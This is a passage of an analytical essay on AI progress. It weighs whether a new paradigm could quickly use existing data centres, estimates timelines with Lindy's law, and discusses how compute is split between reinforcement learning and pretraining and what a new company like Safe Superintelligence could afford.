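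Language models have kept improving since Byrnes published his argument. In June 2026 he said he regretted having said he expected them to plateau. He compared them to chess programs, which get better with each version but will never run a company. On this view, falling losses and rising benchmark scores aren't evidence against his position, which makes it harder to test unless he names in advance tasks that language models will continue to fail.

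In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind lists four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling models and data, technological paradigm shifts, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself. These routes can reinforce one another, so a new paradigm doesn't have to make scaling less useful. Its effect on the value of compute also depends heavily on how much it differs from current methods. Longer memory and learning after release could be added to today's networks, and many groups already work on them with today's chips. A switch to artificial neurons that fire in brief pulses, as the brain's do, might save a great deal of energy but would probably need different hardware.

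### Could developers just use the data centres they have?

Some people reply that none of this matters much, because companies would give any new method all the compute they already own. Scott Alexander makes this case on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. Now that the data centres exist, he argues, a company willing to bet on a new method could quickly train it at the scale of a human brain.

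He doesn't expect a long wait for the method either. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably go on for about as long as it has lasted so far. If the last comparable advance came a years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

a / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25 per cent chance within about five. The rule is a reasonable way to avoid being too sure that the next advance is far off. But it uses only the date of the last advance, so it can't be used to predict whether the next method will run on existing chips or improve with size.

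Reinforcement learning supports his argument about data centres. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in early 2025, used less than 4 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. By that November, Sutskever had heard that companies were spending more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. Developers had redirected a large amount of compute within about a year. But they were still using the same chips to train transformers that pretraining had already made useful, so a larger change would probably take longer.

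Data centres would help less with a method that fails one of the other conditions. Their chips are built to multiply large tables of numbers, so a network whose neurons fire rarely and irregularly would leave much of each chip idle. If the method learns from slow events in the real world, most of the chips would sit idle until data arrived. And if nobody knows how to train large models with it, a big run may do no better than a small one. Adding layers could make a network worse until residual networks arrived, three years after AlexNet. AI systems that run experiments could shorten the time it takes to learn how to scale a new method, but not by much if each informative experiment takes 10^26 FLOP.

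Alexander also expects progress after a paradigm change to continue from where language models stopped, at the same rate. But progress sped up on most of Epoch AI's measures after the move to reasoning models. A method with a different scaling exponent would also change the rate, so extending the current trend could give a forecast that is much too low or too high.

He argues more convincingly that the leading companies have little reason to risk their compute on something else while language models keep improving. This makes a late crossing more of a problem, because the companies that could most easily pay for a test at 10^26 FLOP have the least reason to run it.

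New companies have more reason to try a new method but less money. Sutskever told Patel that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion. He thinks its disadvantage is smaller than it seems, because larger rivals need much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. At the 2025 price, $3 billion would pay for about 45 training runs of 10^26 FLOP if the company spent it on nothing else. That is plenty to test a method that its developers already know how to train at that size, but perhaps not enough to work out how to train it.
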